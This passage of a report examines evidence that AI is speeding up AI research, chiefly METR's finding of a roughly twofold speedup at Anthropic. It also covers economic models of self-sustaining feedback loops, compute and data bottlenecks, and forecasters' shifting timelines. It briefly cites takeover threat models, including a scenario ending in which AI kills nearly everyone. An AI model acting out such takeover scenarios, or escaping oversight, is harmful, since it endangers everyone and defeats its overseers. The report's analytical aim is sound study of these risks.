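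Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked, so it had reasons to want either result. A finding of faster progress would appeal to investors who expect Claude to improve itself, but regulators might respond to it with restrictions. McCandlish's reason for the secrecy, if sincere, also matters for the premise that rivals do not catch up in time. It implies that Anthropic has methods for speeding up research that its competitors lack and could copy, and a leader would need to protect such methods to stay ahead.

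### Why public models can look on trend

The public record shows less acceleration than METR found. In the nine months to September 2026, Epoch's best score rose only slightly faster than its trend since 2024. Several things can hide a company's speedup from outsiders.

Release delays hide only part of a speedup inside a company. Suppose Anthropic's best internal model improved by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 29 a year after that, and that the public saw each model three months late. In the year to October 2026, public scores would rise by about 25.5 points, reflecting nine months at the fast rate and three at the slow one. That is still 1.7 times the old pace. With a six-month delay, it would be about 1.5 times. A constant delay of this length can hide the start of a speedup, but not one that has lasted a year.

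A company can also sell mostly its smaller models. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4.7 was about one point above the trend line through its models up to Opus 4.6, while the more expensive Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Someone who followed only the Opus models that spring would have seen no break in the trend. Anthropic has since kept more models to itself, and the Indian Express lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

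The index may also understate the abilities of models built for research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, although Anthropic found it noticeably better for internal work. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many general skills because it never planned to sell the model. Such a model could speed up research without standing out on a broad set of benchmarks.

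Some of the apparent speedup may be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways, including with public models only. The AECI scores fit fairly well if Anthropic's models jumped when Mythos arrived and then improved 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay thought METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump with a smaller lasting speedup. The difference matters for forecasts because a faster rate would keep raising scores after the one-time gain from a larger model.

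Anthropic's position among its rivals is another reason for caution about the estimated speedup. If it alone had doubled its pace for a year, it would have gained about a year of ordinary progress on everyone else. Between November 2025 and November 2026, its public models caught up with the leaders on Epoch's index but did not pull far ahead. The rest of the gain could be in unreleased models or in abilities that Epoch's index doesn't capture, competitors could have sped up almost as much, or the speedup could have been overestimated. The public evidence therefore fits the lower half of METR's range better than the upper half, though METR has seen a lot that the public hasn't.

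### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters partly because of a rule Anthropic made for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes the version that took effect in July 2026, the company meets the threshold when two things are true:

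1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI that automates research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report for August put the speedup from AI at less than double, while the private version was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

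METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its larger assessment, agrees with the August report that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

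This is a small example of the problem a hidden project inside a known company would pose. Anthropic did not conceal that AI was speeding up its work, and it invited METR in. But the public got a more reassuring account than the private numbers supported, and learned of the difference about three months later. With a speedup of two, a three-month delay leaves outsiders unaware of about six months of progress at the old pace. With a speedup of ten, they would be unaware of two and a half years of progress.

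By early November, Anthropic had changed its language, warning in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. That plan would give Anthropic a strong reason to continue when it reaches its own warning threshold.

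METR's twofold estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has met the threshold. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 20 points a year, doubling it would take 40, well above Anthropic's recent 29. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and METR found nothing that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further. McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy. The result could depend on which baseline the company chooses.

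## Economic models of AI speeding up its own development

METR found that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research. This process can sustain itself only if better AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, even if the supply of people and chips stops growing. Economists have long studied the same problem in other industries, and several groups have adapted their equations to AI. Cunningham and colleagues built the most detailed recent version, dated September 15, 2026.

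### When a loop sustains itself

These models build on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the pace at which researchers improve algorithms depends on the number of researchers and on how efficient the algorithms already are. Past discoveries can speed up progress by giving researchers better tools, or slow it because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first.

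Economists measure these influences with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and all else stays the same. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency produces 0.4% more new improvements per month, an elasticity of 0.4. Doubling efficiency then increases monthly improvements by only about a third. Those improvements are a smaller percentage of the doubled efficiency than before, so growth slows. Growth speeds up only if the elasticity is above one. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below one, which is why steady progress there has taken more and more researchers.

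AI adds a second path. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities along it, so progress accelerates by itself when

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing algorithms, b is their elasticity with respect to AI capability, and c is the elasticity of AI capability with respect to algorithms.

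Two cases with invented numbers show how this works. In both, a is 0.4, c is 0.5, efficiency first doubles in six months, and the number of people and chips stays constant. In the first case, AI helps research moderately, so b is 0.6 and the total is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. In the second, AI helps much more, so b is 1.6 and the total is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before.

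| Doubling of efficiency | Total of 0.7 | Total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 11.2 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| All five | 47 months | 23 months |

If the elasticities total 0.7, the feedback loop dies out. If they total 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and efficiency would become infinite in about 46 months. That is impossible, so the elasticities must fall at some point. Even in this case the acceleration is gradual at first, and after four doublings progress is less than twice as fast as at the start.

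Today's steady progress doesn't show which case applies, because the companies' staff and compute have been growing too. A loop with a total of 0.7 can produce smooth exponential growth as long as those inputs keep growing.

### The 15% threshold

To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three numbers that has to exceed one:

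1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute.
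3. The gain in research effort from one more ECI point is the number nobody knows.

The third number therefore has to exceed 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The actual gain seems lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9% per point.

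The gap between 9% and 15% per point compounds. The best ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a year of progress makes research 1.09^15 ≈ 3.6 times as productive at 9% and about 8 times as productive at 15%. The employees' estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, therefore gives less than half the yearly multiplier the loop would need.

A check based on the amount of code gives a lower figure. If coding was half of a researcher's job, Kwa's simplest model implies that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code led to 2.83 times as much research output, an increase of about 7% per point over 16 points.

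The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Anson Ho guesses that it improves about tenfold a year, not threefold. If so, the return to research would rise to 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate, so AI would already be in a self-sustaining acceleration. But a tenfold gain in efficiency and a fourfold or fivefold increase in compute should together have added about 25 ECI points a year, and the index has risen by only about 15. To match that record, each unit of efficiency would have to add about 4 points instead of 6.5. The threshold would then be about 12%, and the loop would still be too weak to sustain itself, though by a smaller margin than with threefold improvement.

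Other data suggest a higher threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If research effort grew sixfold a year while efficiency still tripled, the return to research would be 0.6 and the threshold would be 25%.

The 9% gain per point is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 8 of the 16 points brought 4% each, the last 8 must have brought about 14% each to reach the same fourfold total. The current gain could therefore be close to the threshold even though the average is 9%.

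They also suggest using spending to estimate the gain. In their model, one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. The gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. For a 15% gain, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. They assume the share is still low, but it may rise. According to an update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay, up 62% from September. That comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

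### Loops that run through money

The calibration leaves out another way for AI to speed up its own development. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the software loop, so the two together can exceed one even when neither does alone. They estimate the software loop at about 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6, so a money loop of 0.5 would take the total past one.

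The money loop matters more for a gradual takeoff than for a sudden one, because it has to wait for data centers and chip factories. It can also be strong for one company before it shows up in the whole economy. A developer whose revenue grows severalfold each year can outbid others for chips, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. Cunningham and colleagues left these loops out of their calibration, partly because the loops are slower.

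### From partial help to full automation

Earlier models mostly concern what happens when AI can do all the work. In Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework, AI takes over more tasks, in both the economy and research, as effective compute grows. This speeds up work on chips and algorithms and attracts more investment. Davidson estimates about three years from partial to full automation, but this depends heavily on how much more effective compute the hardest tasks need than the easier ones, which no past data measure directly.

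Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether software progress could accelerate with hardware held fixed. They assumed an AI that could replace every researcher at a leading company. Companies could then run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, which would give research a large initial boost. Whether progress kept accelerating after that would depend on whether software improved faster than research effort grew.

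Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months. This is a middle value between two sets of estimates. Those for training language models gave eight months but left out improvements made after pretraining, while those based on the falling cost of running models gave just under four months but included cheaper hardware. Eth and Davidson concluded that software probably improves faster than the number of researchers grows, so AI research would accelerate after full automation. They also found that nearly half of algorithm families outside AI had seen almost no efficiency gains in decades. An AI improving its own software could run out of ideas in the same way, though language models show no sign of this yet.

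Eth and Davidson's condition is easier to meet than Cunningham and colleagues' because, once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The last two numbers in the calibration then multiply to 1 and need no estimating, so the condition is met if the return to research exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues' return is exactly 1, the borderline. Software that doubles in efficiency every six months while research effort triples yearly gives a return of about 1.3. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that the new AI researchers are also smarter, which would strengthen the loop.

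### How large and how quick

How much a software explosion would change depends on more than whether the loop sustains itself. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated its size from three uncertain quantities: how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, how quickly the returns diminish, and how far software can improve before it reaches the limits of the hardware. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

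In the hypothetical cases, the initial speedup matters as much as the returns. If full automation made software progress ten times as fast, the first doubling would take 18 days instead of six months.

| Strength of the loop | Doublings of efficiency in the first year | Years of software progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 8 | About 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.2 | No limit in the model, which breaks down after 4.6 months | Up to whatever limit the hardware sets |

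At a strength of 0.7, the loop weakens from the first day but still produces four years of software progress in one year. Growth in compute has supplied roughly half of recent AI progress, so this equals about two years of overall progress. That is longer than most of the leads that followers have had to close since 2023. A finding that the loop can't sustain itself is therefore evidence against an unlimited explosion, but much weaker evidence against a burst large enough to matter to rivals.

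Training time could slow this down. If each new generation takes three months to train, a company gets at most four generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers have ideas. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A run that needs half the compute can finish in half the time on the same chips. But this gives up part of the gain in ability, and some improvements don't need a new training run, so the delay is hard to estimate.

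### Is compute for experiments a bottleneck?

The strongest objection to a software explosion is that researchers need chips to run experiments. A million AI researchers sharing one company's chips might spend most of their time waiting.

Suppose labor and compute for experiments each account for half of research effort, so 1% more of either adds half a percent to the total. If software efficiency doubles on fixed chips, the company gets twice as many AI researchers but only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as much research effort. The return to research then has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Software progress of three- or fourfold a year would not be enough, and Ho's tenfold would barely be enough.

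Compute could be a tighter constraint than in this example, where more labor always helps. If labor and compute are complements, like drivers and trucks, extra labor eventually adds nothing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, even unlimited labor can raise output only to a certain ceiling if compute is fixed. If the two inputs start out equally important, that ceiling is 2^(σ / (1 − σ)) times the initial output.

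| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited AI labor could multiply research effort by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

A modest difference in σ therefore separates a small boost from a practically unlimited one, and the evidence isn't yet good enough to estimate σ that precisely. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared how the companies' mix of labor and compute changed as relative prices changed. Labor and compute are probably substitutes if companies shift most of their budget toward compute when it gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and they are complements if companies keep needing both in similar proportions.

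Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data, depending on whether they assumed that a small experiment can stand in for a large one. When they counted all compute for experiments equally, labor and compute came out as substitutes. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and so counted how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford, labor and compute came out as complements. A unit of computing has become much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment has not, because it uses so many more units, and companies have kept paying for such experiments anyway. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive because they depend on this assumption and because of the quality of the data.

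Large experiments seem to matter, since many ideas that work in small models fail in big ones and algorithms have improved faster at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version of this in an appendix, where improving the quality of algorithms, A, stops helping once A reaches the amount of training compute, T. Capability in this model is min(A, T) × T. Automated researchers could keep raising A, but capability would stop at T² until somebody built more data centers.

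Davidson and Eth reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips can test more ideas every month. In the example with equal shares, effective compute for experiments would then double along with the number of AI researchers, and the return would again have to exceed only 1. In a separate 2025 essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson argued that AI researchers could also choose their experiments better, stop failing ones sooner and write more efficient code. He added that estimates of σ come from periods when the ratio of labor to compute changed moderately, so they are unreliable for a millionfold increase in labor.

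The reply that experiments come to need less compute is the strongest, because this has already happened. But it assumes that companies would stop making their models larger. If training runs grow as fast as efficiency does, each experiment at the new scale needs as much compute as before. In a software explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so runs would stop growing, which supports Davidson's argument. However, researchers have mostly developed algorithms that work well at growing scale, because those were the most useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI working on fixed compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

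A METR experiment shows how quickly extra labor from current AI can stop helping. Cunningham and others had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly flattened out after a few thousand dollars per run. After that, running more copies of the same AI, or running them longer, did not make up for a lack of better ideas. The result suggests a limit on how much a company can gain from adding AI labor, but not on how much it can gain from improving the AI, because a smarter model might find improvements that these agents missed.

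### Data, and progress on some things only

A lack of data could slow the loop even if compute didn't. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as filtering text better or paying experts to write training problems. If he is right, AI researchers who invent better training methods would be working on the smaller part of the problem. However, Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, which would make data less of a constraint over time.

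AI could improve some types of training data more than others. Filtering pretraining text well is a one-time gain. Developers can keep making new practice problems for reinforcement learning, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI could help design them. Data about projects that take people months, or about which research ideas turned out to be good, would be much harder for an AI to produce by itself.

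AI is likely to help with some parts of AI development more than others, which can cause a burst of progress that then stalls. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves only one of two processes that each use half of a training run's compute, the run can at most become twice as efficient. Some gains also have natural limits. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

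Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Economic growth might then look ordinary during a real acceleration, as Yudkowsky expected for different reasons. If the breakthroughs needed for broad ability depend on research judgment that AI lacks, the feedback loop in AI development would fade before AI reached that ability.

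### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion that the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, and he thinks superhuman ability is already arriving in fields where results are easy to check. He doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each improvement makes the next one harder.

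Naam relies heavily on evidence from real research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time, and in July they completed tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time. Naam used the ECI to predict METR's measure for the same period and got about four hours, 16 times as long. He also notes that Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in its research showed no tasks that Claude had completed entirely by itself.

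Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 15% and 9% imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong, compared with Naam's factor of 5 to 10. Different estimates of how much AI helps today can explain most of the difference. At a threshold of 15% per point, Naam's factor corresponds to gains of 1.5% to 3% per point, which would make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive after 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues instead used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported. They thought it was too high, but used it to show that even a generous figure falls short of the threshold.

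| Evidence on how much AI helps | Multiple over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' estimate | 4 | 9% | 1.7 times |
| METR's survey of technical workers, high end | 2 | 4.4% | 3.5 times |
| METR's survey of technical workers, low end | 1.4 | 2.1% | 7 times |

Surveys of individual workers probably still overstate the gain for research as a whole, because compute for experiments doesn't increase when people work faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If labor and compute count equally in research, losing 30% of compute cuts output to 0.7^0.5 ≈ 84% of what it was, and losing 40% of headcount cuts it to 77%. The agents would therefore multiply research output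 by about 1.2 to 1.3, which fits Naam's range. These answers are also opinions, but the researchers had to weigh the agents against something they value.

Naam's estimate of the present therefore seems more realistic than the generous 9%, but it is weaker as a forecast. The gain per point would have to rise a lot, which Amdahl's law suggests is possible because the last steps AI takes over bring the largest gains. Performance on real tasks is also catching up. According to OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, as earlier skeptics of AI progress were.

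### Do METR's findings change the calibration?

Cunningham and colleagues do not appear to have published a new calibration since METR's November report on Anthropic. In a July note, METR (2026), two of them, both of whom work at METR, had called the first calibration "very loose" and a first draft that they hoped to keep improving. They also wrote that none of the reasons for expecting an acceleration to fizzle was overwhelming, so they couldn't rule out a long and rapid one.

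METR's numbers allow a rough update. If the AECI gained 15 points a year until October 2025 and 29 a year afterwards, it rose by about 39 points from February 2025 to October 2026. Even if the employees' estimate of a twelvefold productivity gain is taken at face value, research productivity rose by under 7% per point (12^(1/39) ≈ 1.066), less than the 9% in the September calibration.

The most recent months are harder to judge. The employees' estimate doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's latest internal model. That is a gain of about 7% per point if the newer model was 10 points better, or about 15%, which is at the threshold, if it was only 5 points better. The 5-point case is plausible because the AECI may understate models built for internal research, but an informal poll can't establish which figure is right.

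Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, reports that skeptics instead attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on compute, which they say has been growing even faster than the company's capabilities. METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't cause the speedup. But research also uses compute for experiments and for running AI agents, and Anthropic may have increased these quickly. If so, part of the gain that METR attributes to AI depended on a growing supply of chips and would fade if that growth stopped. To test this, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic spends on each use of its chips.

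### Why past data say little about full automation

All of these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research, which makes it especially hard to use them to predict what happens when AI does all of it.

The return to research is the clearest example. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort measures it correctly only while both grow steadily, which they wouldn't during an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return outside steady growth as work still to do. Using the ratio also means assuming that AI researchers affect progress in the same way as the human researchers they replace. AI researchers might all have the same blind spots and try the same ideas, which would make extra copies less useful, or they might share everything they learn at once, which people can't do.

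Bottlenecks can also appear or vanish at full automation. While people still make the important decisions, a shortage of people limits what more AI labor can add, so the measured gain per ECI point is low. Automating the last human step would remove that limit, and the gain could jump. But it would also make compute scarcer relative to labor than it has ever been, and data from a time when companies needed both can't show how much that would slow progress. Both effects would be largest under full automation, which nobody has observed.

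The companies have some of the missing numbers, but *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found that the leading developers don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues ask for similar figures. They suggest that a company could give teams random amounts of labor and compute, or use AI labor to make that experiment cheaper. The cheapest option is to survey research managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

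## How researchers and forecasters have changed their views

Several of the numbers in the economic models are still unknown, so people who follow AI closely have to rely on judgment. Many have published forecasts and later revised them. A revision is most useful when it includes the old view, the new view and the evidence that came in between. Most revisions are about how soon AI will reach a given level of capability. Fewer are about how fast it will improve after that, and very few are about how many developers will reach that level at about the same time.

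### The scaling years

The clearest change on concentration came from Yudkowsky, who by the 2021 debate had moved away from expecting a small project to overtake everyone. He did not make a similar change on speed, and smooth trends seem to have little effect on his view. He argues from mechanisms, so a run of benchmark scores matters to him only if it reveals something about the mechanism. In an exchange quoted in MIRI's follow-up discussion of the debate, he held that any consistent story about underlying mechanisms gives a less hopeful forecast than freely combining the features one would like to see. Rohin Shah answered that he reasons from what training selects for and doesn't combine features freely.

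Deep learning changed what Yudkowsky emphasizes. In 2008 he imagined an AI that understood its own design. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares stress that developers grow modern AI systems through training and don't understand the systems that result. They argue that a superintelligent AI made this way would kill everyone, whether takeoff lasted weeks or years.

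Gradualists mostly became more confident. Some argued that models able to write mediocre code were evidence for their view, because such models make ordinary engineers a little faster long before they can replace them. They reasoned that AI would start helping with its own development at about the same time as with other work, and that forecasters could estimate the speed of takeoff from how fast AI improves while people still do the research.

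### Longer forecasts in 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI learns to do all coding by itself in 2027, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent later the same year. This is a fast takeoff, and in one of the scenario's two endings the AI kills nearly everyone. The group chose 2027 as the single most likely year, though Kokotajlo's median was 2028.

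Forecasts then moved later for several months. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 despite setting benchmark records, according to Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian edition of an article for MIT Technology Review. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in early 2026 that many people had moved their forecasts later over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's performance is (Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). He also expected real-world inertia to delay any society-wide change.

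At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts back to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave his own forecast as around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The revision mainly delayed the expected dates, but it also lengthened the gap between them. The scenario put less than a year between autonomous coding and superintelligence, and the new dates are a few years apart. The comparison is rough because the scenario was a single most likely story, while the new dates are medians.

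When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measured progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. But the scenario now looks too cautious about how much AI speeds up AI research, a feedback loop that matters more for takeoff than test scores do. It predicted that AI would double the pace of AI research in early 2027, and METR's finding at Anthropic came a few months before that.

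The group now publishes revisions every quarter. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with every seven months in the original trend. That spring the group told Todd that it thought AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. In the default version of its model, takeoff was about two years after that point.

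### Ryan Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has documented his changes of mind in the most detail. In spring 2026 he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives his reasons:

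- Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 beat them again.
- AI agents had finished software projects that would take people months or years, including a compiler for the programming language C that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.
- He expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026.
- Better software around the models improved their work on very large tasks more than he had thought.

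He also said he had underestimated AI's time horizon on easily checked programming tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now looked about 20 times as long. On such tasks an AI can write its own tests and keep revising its code until it passes, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result.

Greenblatt tried this himself. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. On an AI research task that involved improving something experts had already optimized, they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which ones to pursue. He thought AI's judgment was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work independently, and he counted this as evidence for longer timelines.

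Unusually, he also forecast the speed of takeoff. He measured it from parity in AI research, when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, to AI that beats the top human experts at practically any work they can do remotely. His median for the time between the two was about 1.75 years, if parity arrives before 2035, but his median dates for them were about 3.5 years apart. The figures differ because the time until parity and the time after it could each be far longer than expected but can't be less than zero. The median total of two such delays is longer than the sum of their medians.

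For other forecasters too, subtracting one published median date from another makes takeoff look slower than they expect. Greenblatt also expected a shorter gap if parity arrived early, for example in 2028, so in his view a move toward earlier dates implies a faster takeoff.

His second revision was larger. *My picture of the present in AI*, from the same spring, estimated that AI had made engineering work at the leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain in labor would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

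After METR reported a speedup of about two in November, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong. He called the report a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that produces a podcast about AI risk. The top of his old range, 1.3, is also the bottom of the range METR considers plausible, so whether he was wrong depends on whether METR's central estimate is about right.

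He had partly committed himself to this reaction in advance. In April, when Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, he thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely but wrote that believing in one would radically shorten his timelines (Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*). He meant a gain as useful as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling overall progress requires a four- to ninefold gain in labor. Accepting METR's estimate therefore comes close to accepting the fourfold gain that he had said would change his mind.

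### Ajeya Cotra and others after METR's report

In 2020 Cotra wrote a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. By October 2025, when she recorded an interview with Rob Wiblin, she thought an intelligence explosion might be approaching. She came third among more than 400 people in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

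Even so, her forecasts for 2026 looked too low within about a month. When she made them, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March she wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). Greenblatt's comparison from that spring gives her median for parity in AI research as early 2030, a year before his.

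On November 6 she called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by then. But it concerns the speed of progress as well as the arrival date, because the date depends on each gain bringing the next one sooner.

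| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2008: a small project could overtake everyone | 2021: possible, but probably not the main expectation | How concentrated |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025: median of 2028 | December 2025: around 2030 | How soon |
| Greenblatt | Before spring 2026: 15% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Spring 2026: just under 30% | How soon |
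| Greenblatt | 2026: AI speeds up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times | November 2026: "seriously wrong"; superintelligence in one to two years | How fast and how soon |
| Cotra | 2020: even odds of transformative AI by 2052 | Spring 2026: median of early 2030 for parity in AI research | How soon, with a changed definition |
| Todd | Spring 2026: too early to call an acceleration | November 2026: Claude's share of research extrapolates to near-full automation by the end of 2027 | How soon and how fast |

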